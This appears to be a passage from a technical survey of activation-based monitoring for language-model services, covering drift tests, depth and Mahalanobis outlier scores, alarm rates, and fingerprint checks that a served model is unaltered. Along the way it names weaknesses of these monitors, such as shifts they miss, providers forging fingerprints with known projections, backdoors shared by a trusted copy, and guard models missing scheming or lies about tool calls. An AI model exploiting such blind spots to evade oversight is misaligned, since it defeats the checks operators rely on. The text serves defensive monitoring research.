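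Another approach, from Viehmann (2021), *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances for bridging the gap*, changes the distance to compare the window with only the best-matching part of the reference sample. Suppose half the reference values are 0 and half are 10, and every value in the window is 0. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is 5, but the distance to the best-matching half of the reference is 0. A monitor that uses this distance doesn't raise an alarm on a weekend when users ask about fewer subjects than usual.

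If the window may match any half of the reference, each kind of input can up to double in frequency without affecting the distance. The support chatbot's Spanish questions could rise from 5 to 10 percent unnoticed, but a rise to 40 percent would still increase the distance. If the test uses slices, the best-matching half can differ between them, which makes the test more permissive than intended.

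### A monitoring budget

Suppose a service handles 20,000 conversations a day, averaging 1,000 tokens each, on an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. The operator monitors four layers spread through the model. At each layer, the monitor averages the activations over each conversation, removes the dominant component, and projects the result onto 128 fixed slices. The reference sample is 100,000 conversations drawn from four ordinary weeks.

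Each conversation then requires storing 4 × 128 = 512 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, the reference sample takes 205 megabytes and each day of traffic adds 41 megabytes. Storing the unprojected reference averages takes 6.6 gigabytes but lets the operator redraw the slices later. Storing every token's activation at the four layers would take 6.6 terabytes. Averaging and projecting add about two millionths to the model's computation.

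The monitor tests every 1,000 conversations, or about once every 72 minutes, and also tests each full day's conversations. To limit false alarms to an average of one a month, the operator allows one every two months from each kind of test, which sets the significance level at 1/1,200 for short windows and 1/60 for daily ones. The statistic is the average squared difference between projected means, and one permutation test combines the four layers. With 11,999 shuffles for a short window and 599 for a daily one, either test raises an alarm if the observed statistic ranks in the top 10.

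How much drift this can detect depends on the activations. Assume a participation ratio of 200, and a new topic whose centre is half as far from the overall mean as a typical conversation. Adjusting the earlier power calculation for the larger reference sample and stricter thresholds gives roughly these results, for a 90 percent chance of detection:

| New topic's share of conversations | Window that detects it | Delay after a sudden start |
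|---|---|---|
| 6.4 percent or more | 1,000 conversations | 1.2 to 2.4 hours |
| 1.4 to 6.4 percent | One day | 1 to 2 days |
| Less than 1.4 percent | Neither, reliably | May go unnoticed |

With 32 slices, the share needed for reliable detection in a short window rises from 6.4 to about 9 percent, and with unlimited slices it falls to about 4.8 percent. More slices therefore help less than longer windows. Noise in the reference sample also limits how much longer windows can help. With 100,000 reference conversations, no window could reliably reveal a share much below 0.6 percent.

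These figures assume independent conversations. If repeated requests from the same customers mean that four conversations provide only as much information as one independent conversation, the daily threshold doubles to about 2.8 percent. The calculation also covers only changes in the mean. A change in how the activations vary or correlate could take much longer to detect, and averaging over each conversation may hide it completely.

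The operator should also allow time to investigate alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* notes that drift can arise in users' prompts, the retrieval system, the tools or the safety policy. A quick first step is to rank recent conversations by their dot product with the difference between the two mean vectors and read those at the top. The operator can then have people check the answers in 100 randomly chosen conversations on the new topic. If 5 percent of answers are normally wrong, ten or more errors would occur by chance less than 3 percent of the time. With one false alarm and three real but harmless changes a month, checking 100 conversations after every alarm would add up to 400 a month.

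## Can projections flag a single unfamiliar input?

A two-sample test compares how the values in two samples are spread, but a single input has no spread. If the window holds one vector, the order-1 Wasserstein distance on a slice is the average absolute difference between its projected value and those of the reference vectors. Averaging over all slices gives a constant times the vector's average Euclidean distance from the reference vectors. This result is never zero, even for an ordinary input, so the operator needs to know its typical size for other inputs to interpret it.

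The operator therefore tests a single new vector by its rank, scoring it and the reference vectors in the same way and flagging it if its score is among the most extreme 1 percent. As in a permutation test, this keeps the false alarm rate at or below 1 percent.

*Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2023) uses the same ranks for single texts and whole collections. It measures how central a text is by its average cosine distance from a corpus, then ranks the text by the share of the corpus that is no more central than it is. Averaging these ranks over a second corpus gives a two-sample test. Synthetic texts had an average rank of 0.41 when compared with human-written ones, where 0.5 would mean no difference. With 500 texts from each corpus, the estimate varied by only about 0.009, so the difference was clear. But a single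 synthetic text was less central than a randomly chosen human one only 59 percent of the time, which is little better than chance.

Some methods avoid the problem by treating a single input as a whole sample, as ASK-NN does with the tokens of a response. *A sliced-Wasserstein distance-based approach for out-of-class-distribution detection* (Shifat-E-Rabbi, Rubaiyat and colleagues, 2023) treats an image as a distribution of brightness over the plane, so it can compute sliced distances between images. The methods below instead reduce each input to one vector.

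### Outlyingness and depth

Random projection outlyingness measures how far an input lies from the middle of the reference sample on its worst slice. Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Random Projection Outlyingness for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, trace it to work by Donoho and Gasko in 1992. For an input *x* and a set of random slices, it is

O(x) = max over slices θ of |θ·x − median| / MAD.

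The median is taken over the reference projections on the slice. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of those projections from their median. Both resist outliers, so a few bad vectors in the reference sample have little effect. The projection depth, 1/(1 + O), reverses the score so that central inputs score high.

Integrated rank-weighted depth uses tail probabilities instead of distances. On each slice, it takes the share of reference projections at or below the input's value and the share above it, keeps the smaller, and averages the results over slices:

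D(x) = average over θ of min{F_θ(θ·x), 1 − F_θ(θ·x)}.

Here F_θ is the cumulative distribution of the reference projections. The depth is at most 1/2. *Differentially private multivariate medians* (2022), which credits the definition to Ramsay and co-authors, doubles the depth so that its maximum is 1.

In a two-dimensional example, the reference points are (−4, −4), (−2, −1), (0, 0), (2, 1) and (4, 4), which lie roughly along a diagonal. The new inputs are (3, 2) and (3, −2). The reference median is 0 on all three slices.

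| Slice | Reference, sorted | MAD | Distance in MADs: (3, 2) and (3, −2) | Smaller tail: (3, 2) and (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | −4, −1, 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 2 and 2 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 and 8.5 | 0.4 and 0 |

The input (3, 2) has an outlyingness of 2 and a depth of 0.27, while (3, −2) has an outlyingness of 8.5 and a depth of 0.13. The two inputs look equally ordinary on either axis alone, and only the sloping slice shows that (3, −2) lies off the diagonal. Moving that input ten times farther out, to (30, −20), raises its outlyingness to 85 and lowers its depth to 0, its minimum.

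If the reference projections for each slice are stored as a sorted list, scoring a new input on 100 slices in 4,096 dimensions takes about 410,000 multiplications and a quick search of each list.

### The Mahalanobis distance

The usual rival is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the reference mean μ, allowing for the covariance Σ:

M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

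The Mahalanobis distance M(x) is the ordinary distance from the mean after whitening. It equals the largest outlyingness over all slices if we replace the median with the mean and the MAD with the standard deviation. The largest value occurs at the slice pointing along Σ⁻¹(x − μ), so the worst slice can be computed directly, whereas random projection outlyingness relies on one of its random slices being close to the worst one.

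The formula needs a good estimate of the covariance. Suppose an operator fits the mean μ and covariance Σ to 10,000 Gaussian vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The squared distances of those vectors average about 4,096, while those of new vectors from the same Gaussian average about 6,900. A threshold based on the fitted vectors would flag nearly every new input, so the operator has to set it using held-out vectors. Depth mostly avoids this problem because its random slices are not fitted to the reference sample.

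### TRUSTED

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, used integrated rank-weighted depth to detect unfamiliar texts sent to a classifier. Their method, TRUSTED, works as follows:

1. Run the text through the classifier, note the predicted class, and average the text's activations over all layers.
2. Do the same for the training texts, and keep those with the same predicted class.
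3. Compute the depth of the new average among the kept ones.
4. Flag the text if its depth is below a threshold.

They tested it on three encoders that were standard at the time, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Each classifier was trained to label film reviews by sentiment (SST2 and IMDB), newsgroup posts by topic (20Newsgroup), or questions by type (TREC). The unfamiliar texts came from the other datasets and from four more, including image captions and translation data. The averages below cover 1,440 combinations of encoder, dataset, random seed and training checkpoint. The third column shows how often, in percent, a familiar text scored as more typical than an unfamiliar one. The last column shows the false alarm rate when the threshold catches 95 percent of unfamiliar texts.

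| Score | Activations | Ranked correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (TRUSTED) | Average of all layers | 97.0 | 15.4 |
| Depth | Last layer | 92.6 | 37.8 |
| Mahalanobis | Last layer | 93.8 | 19.8 |
| Mahalanobis | Average of all layers | 81.2 | 40.2 |

TRUSTED beat the best version of the Mahalanobis distance by about 3 points. The advantage came from combining depth with several layers, as depth was the weaker score on the last layer alone. Colombo and colleagues suggest that averaged activations are too far from Gaussian for the Mahalanobis distance, while depth assumes no particular distribution. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) also found that depth benefits from more layers. On four German datasets, averaging the depth scores of separate layers gave 93, 99, 85 and 93 percent, compared with 61, 91, 80 and 58 percent for the last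 layer.

The margin also depended on the task. On TREC, the Mahalanobis distance scored 99.0 percent and TRUSTED 97.6, and the Mahalanobis distance raised about a third as many false alarms. On SST2, TRUSTED scored 93.8 percent and the Mahalanobis distance 86.3, but TRUSTED still flagged 31 percent of familiar texts. Longer training of the classifier generally made detection worse, and on RoBERTa the Mahalanobis distance overtook TRUSTED after 10,000 training steps.

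### How depth compares with newer detectors

Recent comparisons on language models mostly leave out projection depth. The closest thing to a ranking is an indirect comparison that uses the Mahalanobis distance as a shared baseline. TRUSTED beat that baseline modestly in 2022, and newer detectors beat it by much more.

AP-OOD, a detector published by Hofmann and colleagues in 2026, starts from the Mahalanobis distance. The square of this distance is a sum over *d* directions, each contributing the squared gap between the input's projection and the mean's. AP-OOD learns the directions instead of taking them from the covariance matrix. It also replaces the plain average over tokens with one that gives more weight to the tokens that project furthest along each learned direction, because a plain average can hide differences between texts. For example, if every familiar text has one token at (1,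 1) and one at (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar text has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both average to (0, 0), so no projection of the averages can distinguish them.

Hofmann and colleagues tested detectors on a model that summarizes BBC news, with thresholds set to accept 95 percent of familiar articles. On activations from the part of the model that processes the input, the Mahalanobis distance missed 40 percent of unfamiliar texts on average, and AP-OOD missed 5 percent. Articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* were the hardest to detect. The Mahalanobis distance missed 92 percent of them, and AP-OOD missed 13 percent. The improvement was much smaller in translation, where AP-OOD missed 70 percent and the best earlier method missed 77 percent.

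*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) represents each prompt with three embedding models and uses four counts to measure how it fits among the neighbours of about 40,000 safe prompts. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the method caught 95 percent of the harmful texts with a false alarm rate of 2 percent. A variant of the Mahalanobis distance had a false alarm rate of 97 percent at the same detection rate. However, the safe examples were mostly instructions to an assistant, so a detector could do well just by telling tweets from instructions. On XSTest, a set of direct prompts to a chatbot, the method's false alarm rate was 81 to 88 percent. Two of the four counts also use the other prompts under test, so a prompt's score does not depend on that prompt alone.

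Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to deployment in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour, such as scheming and lying about failed tool calls. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught 38.8 percent of the omitted misbehaviour. Adding the Mahalanobis distance of its activations raised this to 44.8 percent. Detection of jailbreaks rose from 46 to 65 percent, but the combination still caught under 3 percent of insecure code and of lies about missing tools.

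The choice of vectors may matter more than the formula used to score them. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared many detectors on language-model embeddings and found that embedding quality mattered most. Deep-learning detectors did no better than simple ones such as the distance to the nearest neighbours. The TRUSTED results are consistent with this, since switching layers changed the Mahalanobis score by 12.6 points. A depth score on a good embedding could therefore be competitive today, but these comparisons don't show that it would outperform other detectors.

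### Several clusters and curved shapes

Outlyingness assumes that the reference sample has one centre. Bauw and colleagues tested the effect of having several by treating one to four classes of images as normal. With 1,000 random projections of the raw pixels, outlyingness ranked 85 percent of pairs of handwritten digits correctly when one digit class was treated as normal, but only 67 percent when four were.

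Their remedy, deep random projection outlyingness, first passes each image through a network that reduces it to 32 numbers. They trained the network to make normal images less outlying on a fixed set of random slices. Averaging over the slices worked better in training than taking the maximum. The method raised the two results to 90 and 79 percent. Most of the gain probably comes from the trained network rather than the slices, because Deep SVDD, which trains the same kind of network to gather normal images around a single point, scored 89 and 79 percent. On CIFAR-10 photographs with four normal classes, neither method scored above 54 percent.

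Projection depth can also misjudge inputs when the reference vectors form a curved shape, because the region it treats as central is always convex, with no dents or holes. If the reference vectors form two interlocking crescents, the region also covers the empty space between them. *Kernel Random Projection Depth for Outlier Detection* (Tamamori, 2023) corrects this by computing the kernel similarity between every pair of reference vectors, taking the principal components of the resulting matrix, and measuring projection depth in those new coordinates. A convex region there can be a curved or divided region in the original space.

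The repair raised correct rankings from 81.7 to 88.2 percent on average across twelve benchmark datasets. Kernel principal components with a simpler score reached 86.4 percent, so depth accounted for only part of the improvement. The datasets had at most 274 dimensions. The method also needs a table of similarities between all pairs of reference vectors, which has 100 million entries for 10,000 vectors, and must compare each new input with every reference vector.

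### Where the scores go wrong

An input can be extremely odd in one respect and ordinary in every other. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, and one input is shifted by 10 standard deviations in a single coordinate. By the earlier dilution calculation, its projection moves by only about 0.16 on a typical slice. With unlimited slices, its depth depends only on its length ‖x‖:

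D(x) = (1/π) arctan(√d / ‖x‖).

An ordinary input has ‖x‖ close to √d and a depth close to 0.25. The shift lowers the depth to about 0.248, a change about as large as the normal variation among ordinary inputs. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the score would flag this input only about 11 percent of the time. With 1,000 slices, detection is even less likely, because the random error from the slices is more than twice the change. The Mahalanobis distance does no better here, since it also depends only on length when all directions have equal variance.

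Searching every slice for the worst one doesn't help either. In 4,096 dimensions, any 4,096 reference vectors lie on some flat surface. If the sample has fewer than 8,192 vectors, that is more than half of them. They all project to the same value on the slice perpendicular to that surface, so the MAD is zero and almost any new input has infinite outlyingness.

A fixed list of directions works much better. Checking each of the 4,096 coordinates against a threshold of about 4.7 standard deviations keeps false alarms at 1 percent, and a shift of 10 standard deviations is well above that threshold. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes one such score, which counts the sparse autoencoder features that an input activates but no trusted example did. The score can catch an input that is unusual in one feature if the autoencoder's dictionary contains that feature.

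The opposite mistake is to give an odd input a high depth. Suppose the reference sample forms two equal clusters, 20 units apart with a spread of 1, and a new input falls halfway between them. On the slice that joins the clusters, half the reference values lie on each side of the input, so it has the highest possible tail probability, 0.5. Its outlyingness and Mahalanobis distance along that slice are close to zero. By all three scores, it is more typical than any real example. With unequal clusters, such as the support chatbot's 95 percent English and 5 percent Spanish questions, the median falls in the larger cluster, and an ordinary Spanish question would be about 28 MADs from the median along the same slice.

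TRUSTED partly avoids this by comparing each text only with its predicted class. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a prompt filter, measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the centres of its safe and unsafe examples and uses the smaller distance. A general chatbot has no such classes, but an operator can divide the reference sample into clusters and score each input against the nearest one.

A single Gaussian cluster in high dimensions also has almost no points near its centre. Ganguly and colleagues measured 10,000 safe-text embeddings with 1,024 coordinates each and found most of them in a thin shell around the mean, with almost none near it. An input at the exact centre would have a depth of 0.5, twice that of an ordinary input. The operator can catch it by flagging unusually high depths as well as low ones.

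Harmless requests can also be unfamiliar, and improving the geometry will not remove the false alarms they cause. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, which was absent from the reference sample. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4 percent. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference sample cut this to 7.6 percent, while the detection of misbehaviour stayed at 44.8 percent. This fix is easy once someone has noticed the problem, but it would also make harmful requests in Swahili look more familiar, so the guard model would have to detect them from their content.

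Some harmless requests resemble harmful ones. At its best, Ganguly and colleagues' method wrongly flagged 22 percent of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that chatbots tend to refuse, while the guard model Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 15 percent. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recommends treating distance from a reference sample as a sign of familiarity, not of confidence in the answer. By the same reasoning, an input that scores as typical may still lead to a wrong or dangerous reply.

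### How many alarms are real

Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90 percent of those with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. In a million inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and about 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 1 in 112.

The table repeats this calculation for lower false alarm rates and for two published results, assuming that they would carry over to live traffic.

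| Detector | Unfamiliar inputs caught | False alarm rate | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTED, average result | 95% | 15.4% | 1 in 1,620 |
| *Trust The Typical*, on OffensEval | 95% | 2.0% | 1 in 213 |
| Example above | 90% | 1% | 1 in 112 |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 90% | 0.1% | 1 in 12 |
| A hundred times fewer | 90% | 0.01% | 1 in 2.1 |

Catching more unfamiliar inputs barely changes these odds. Even with perfect detection, only one alarm in 101 is real when the false alarm rate is 1 percent. Lowering the false alarm rate helps far more, but setting a threshold for a very low rate requires a large reference sample. At a rate of 0.01 percent, about one vector in a sample of 10,000 falls beyond the threshold, so the threshold's position depends mostly on chance. In a sample of a million, about 100 vectors would fall beyond it.

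For the service with 20,000 conversations a day, the 1 percent detector would raise about 202 alarms daily, roughly two of them real. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 17 hours. The operator could instead send flagged conversations to a slower second check. If that check kept 90 percent of the real alarms and 1 percent of the false ones, about 45 percent of the remaining alarms would be real, and the two stages together would catch 81 percent of unfamiliar inputs. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Another distance-based score would probably flag the same Swahili conversations, whereas a guard model that reads the text might not.

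## Can projected activations show that a model has been altered?

One way to check whether a model has been altered is to replay the provider's tokens through a trusted copy of the model and compare the activations token by token. This paired design can need far less data than a drift monitor.

### What pairing removes

In an unpaired test, which compares activations from different conversations, the alteration has to stand out from all the differences between those conversations, whereas in a paired test on the same conversations it only has to stand out from rounding noise.

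*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the rounding noise by changing the batch size, the number of requests that the hardware processes together. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, the typical difference between two runs at the end of a prompt was about 1 percent of the activation's length for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and half a percent for Gemma 3 4B. When the two runs processed different tokens, the difference was close to 100 percent.

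Suppose a provider's quantization (storing weights in fewer bits) moves every activation by 5 percent of its length, in an unrelated direction that changes from token to token. The average activation hardly moves, and the average squared length rises by only 0.25 percent. With a participation ratio of 200, an unpaired comparison of squared lengths would need about 29,000 independent vectors in each sample to detect that rise. In a paired test with 1 percent rounding noise, the squared difference at each token would be about 26 times its usual size, so one token may be enough to detect the change.

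The verifier has to replay the provider's tokens, not just send the same prompt to both models. In Khatri's bf16 runs, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1 percent of inputs, even when the model always chose its most probable token. By the twentieth token, the two runs were producing different tokens for 25 percent of inputs.

### How few numbers preserve a distance

Comparing full activations would require the provider to send at least 4,096 numbers per token. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma suggests sending a random projection instead. Take any N points in D dimensions and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1. If we project the points onto k random perpendicular directions and multiply the results by √(D/k), then with high probability every squared distance between two points stays within a factor of 1 ± ε, provided that

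k ≥ C ln N / ε²,

where C is a constant. The original dimension D does not appear in this condition.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma covers all pairwise distances at once, which requires more dimensions than a verifier needs. One standard version requires about 330 dimensions to keep all distances among 1,000 points within 50 percent of their original values. A verifier needs only one distance per token, between the served activation and the trusted one, and can average over tokens.

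To see how accurate one projected distance is, let δ be the difference between the two activations, and let P be a k × D matrix whose rows are random perpendicular unit vectors. By symmetry, we can instead fix the rows of P as the first k coordinate axes and give δ a random direction. The fraction of the squared length that the projection keeps, ‖Pδ‖²/‖δ‖², is then the sum of k squared coordinates of a random unit vector, which averages k/D.

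Each coordinate is nearly Gaussian with variance 1/D, so its square has a standard deviation of about √2/D. The k squares are nearly independent, so their sum has a standard deviation of about √(2k)/D. Dividing this by the sum's mean, k/D, gives a relative spread of about √(2/k).

| Numbers kept, k | Share of squared distance kept, D = 4,096 | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2,048 | 1 |
| 8 | 1/512 | 0.5 |
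| 32 | 1/128 | 0.25 |

Projection shrinks the alteration and the rounding noise by the same factor on average, so their ratio stays about the same. In the quantization example, the alteration's squared length is 25 times the noise's total squared length across all directions. In an unpaired test, projection also roughly preserves the ratio of the shift to the activations, but that ratio is already very small. The test has to detect a shift with a squared length of 1 among activations with a squared length of about 4,096.

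Smaller alterations take more tokens to detect. Suppose an alteration only doubles the average squared difference, and the differences at separate tokens point in unrelated directions. By a rough Gaussian calculation, detecting it 90 percent of the time at a false alarm rate of 1 percent takes about six tokens with k = 8 and two with k = 32. If the differences at all tokens point in the same direction, averaging over tokens doesn't correct for an unlucky draw of P, so a larger k is safer.

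Massive activations can distort this calculation. Near 10,000, the numbers that bf16 can represent are 64 apart. If the other 4,095 coordinates have variance 1, one rounding step in a coordinate of that size is as long as the rest of the activation vector. A verifier should therefore leave out the affected tokens or limit how much any one token can contribute.

### Activation-DiFR step by step

The scheme that Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, Activation-DiFR, works as follows:

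1. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same k × D matrix P, with perpendicular rows.
2. While answering a request, the provider multiplies the activation at each token by P and stores the k resulting numbers. These are the fingerprint.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and the response through a trusted copy of the model and projects its own activations with P.
4. At each token, the verifier computes the ordinary distance between the two projected vectors.
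5. The verifier limits extreme distances to a set maximum, averages over a batch of tokens, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The threshold comes from honest runs on trusted hardware, where the two sides differ only by rounding noise. Replaying a response takes less time than generating it, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of replaying at three to five times that of generating.

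The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Each model answered 2,000 prompts from UltraChat in up to 512 tokens each. The reference configuration used bf16 precision and the serving program vLLM on an H200 graphics processor. Other honest configurations used an older A100, split the model across four processors, or replaced vLLM with software from Hugging Face.

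The altered configurations stored the weights in 4 bits, stored the model's memory of earlier tokens (the KV cache) in 8 bits, raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or used the wrong random seed. Half of the tokens were used to set thresholds and the other half to test them.

The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that an altered batch scores higher than an unaltered one. The strict AUC counts only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. For both, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

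| Tokens | 4-bit weights: AUC | Strict AUC | 8-bit cache: AUC | Strict AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Two tokens give an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights, but an operator who wants few false alarms should use at least four. The batches were drawn at random from all of a configuration's tokens. Neighbouring tokens in one response may have similar errors, so checking a single response could take more tokens.

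The wrong seed is a useful control because it changes which tokens the model picks but not how it computes their activations. Its AUC was still 0.87 with 16 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues attribute such results to small differences between the test hardware and the pooled honest configurations. The strict AUC was 0.506, close to chance, so it is the better measure here.

### What the provider has to send

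The main alternative is TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the final layer's activations and encodes them as a polynomial, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Ong and colleagues reported perfect detection of changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC missed small deviations such as quantization when it used a single threshold for all models, so they fitted new thresholds for both methods before comparing them.

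The next table shows the bytes per token that each method needed to detect the 8-bit cache with a strict AUC of 0.999.

| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 on both sides | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 on both sides | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, served on A100, checked on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

The average can fall below one byte per token because the provider can skip tokens. The 7.25-byte figure is the average for eight one-byte numbers on 29 of every 32 tokens. For the service with 20,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each day, that is 145 megabytes a day, compared with 640 megabytes for TOPLOC and about 164 gigabytes for full activations with 4,096 numbers in bf16.

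The verifier can replay a random sample of responses instead of all of them. If a provider alters 1 percent of responses, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered response. But a false alarm rate of 1 percent per response would produce about three false alarms in that sample. Each response has hundreds of tokens, which give the verifier enough data to use a much stricter threshold for raising an alarm.

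### Harmless noise

Checking Qwen3-30B-A3B took 26 times as much data when the hardware didn't match, 7.25 bytes per token instead of 0.28. The two processors round differently, so the distances from honest runs spread out and overlap with those from a small alteration. Judging by the output tokens, the Hugging Face software deviated about as much as the 8-bit cache did for this model, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main honest sample. A statistical test can't determine which differences are harmless, so someone has to decide. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that operators run the reference system with a small deliberate change, such as an 8-bit cache, and tolerate deviations up to the size that change produces.

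The effect of batch size also depends on the number format. In Khatri's experiments, changing the batch size disturbed activations about one-eighth as much in fp16, another 16-bit format, as in bf16. This matches fp16's three extra bits of precision. But fp16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, and Gemma 3 4B's activations exceeded that limit, which made its results unusable. In 32-bit arithmetic, almost all of Llama's and Qwen's prompt activations were identical across batch sizes.

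It may be possible to eliminate the noise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, emulated several types of NVIDIA processor in software and reproduced inference bit for bit, without the slower settings that usually guarantee repeatable results. The rounding errors are then evidence of which software and hardware the provider used, and any mismatch is suspicious. The method requires the provider to disclose enough about how it ran the computation, and it fails with operations whose order varies unpredictably. When it works, checking for exact equality is a stronger test than any threshold on a distance.

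### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

Activation-DiFR requires the verifier to have the trusted weights, so customers can use it on open models but not closed ones. The company that owns a closed model can still use the method to check its own servers or a partner's.

Matching fingerprints also don't show that the model generated the text. A provider could write any response, run it through the correct model, and submit valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR, which checks the sampled tokens.

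They also argue that a provider can't save money by faking fingerprints, because it would have to run the full model to compute them. This is a good argument against quiet cost-cutting, but it is weaker if the provider has another motive. Such a provider may be willing to pay for both computations, and it knows the matrix P and therefore its blind directions.

### A cryptographic alternative

Cryptography can let a verifier check a computation without replaying it. The strongest option, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that the computation followed stated rules without revealing its contents. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days.

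*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi et al., 2026) proposes a lighter scheme. The provider fits polynomials to the model's activations and publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic tag that fixes the polynomials' values. The verifier then asks for the values at certain points, concentrating on the layers that matter most to the output. The provider returns them with short proofs that they match the commitment, which the verifier can check without a GPU. On LLaMA2, the scheme added 0.97 percent to the provider's inference time, and verification took another 0.12 percent.

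The commitment stops a provider from changing the record afterwards, but the provider could still commit to activations from the wrong computation. Baser and colleagues state that the commitment checks alone do not establish where the values came from. The chance of accepting a wrong output depends on which points the verifier examines, so the guarantee is statistical, as with fingerprints. The scheme best suits a client who can't run the model.

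### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, also alters a model. If the auditor has the original, pairing can also help identify what the new data taught the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the differences in a middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens. These average differences indicated the subject of the new training data, even though the web texts were unrelated to it.

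To interpret these vectors, the researchers translated them into related words and also added the vectors to the model's activations as it generated text. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and adding the vectors made the model write baking instructions. An AI agent given these results and five test prompts identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded in 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

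These models were easy cases because their training data was so uniform. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts greatly weakened the traces, though in one Llama model it also weakened the false beliefs that the training was meant to instil. When the training data contained equal amounts of both, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded the grade for naming the broad topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. A provider who fine-tunes on varied data could therefore leave nothing for this method to interpret, although a paired distance might still show that the weights had changed.

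Describing activation differences in words can also mislead. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a control experiment on how often the generated descriptions mentioned words that other altered models had been trained on. Such errors were rare except for generic words. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40 percent of the descriptions of models trained on other words, so its appearance in a description was weak evidence that the model had been trained on it.

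A fingerprint of eight numbers can't support this kind of reading because it discards almost everything about the direction of the change. Storing the full averages takes little space, since five vectors of 4,096 numbers take 82 kilobytes at 4 bytes per number.

Comparing models that don't share coordinates is harder. To test whether one model derives from another, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each model arranges the same inputs relative to one another. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed CKA for two unrelated sets of 200 random vectors in 8,192 dimensions and got 0.976, where 1 means a perfect match. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so both sets had almost the same arrangement.

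A standard correction reduced the CKA score to 0.001. But corrected scores for unrelated language models still ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, probably because similar training produces similar representations. A high CKA score is therefore poor evidence that a provider is serving the advertised model.

### Backdoors

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a code word. If someone adds the backdoor after the auditor has saved a trusted copy, a paired test on ordinary inputs may detect the changed weights. If the trusted copy already contains the backdoor, both models respond to the trigger in the same way and their fingerprints match. The auditor then has to recognize the unusual processing without relying on the comparison.

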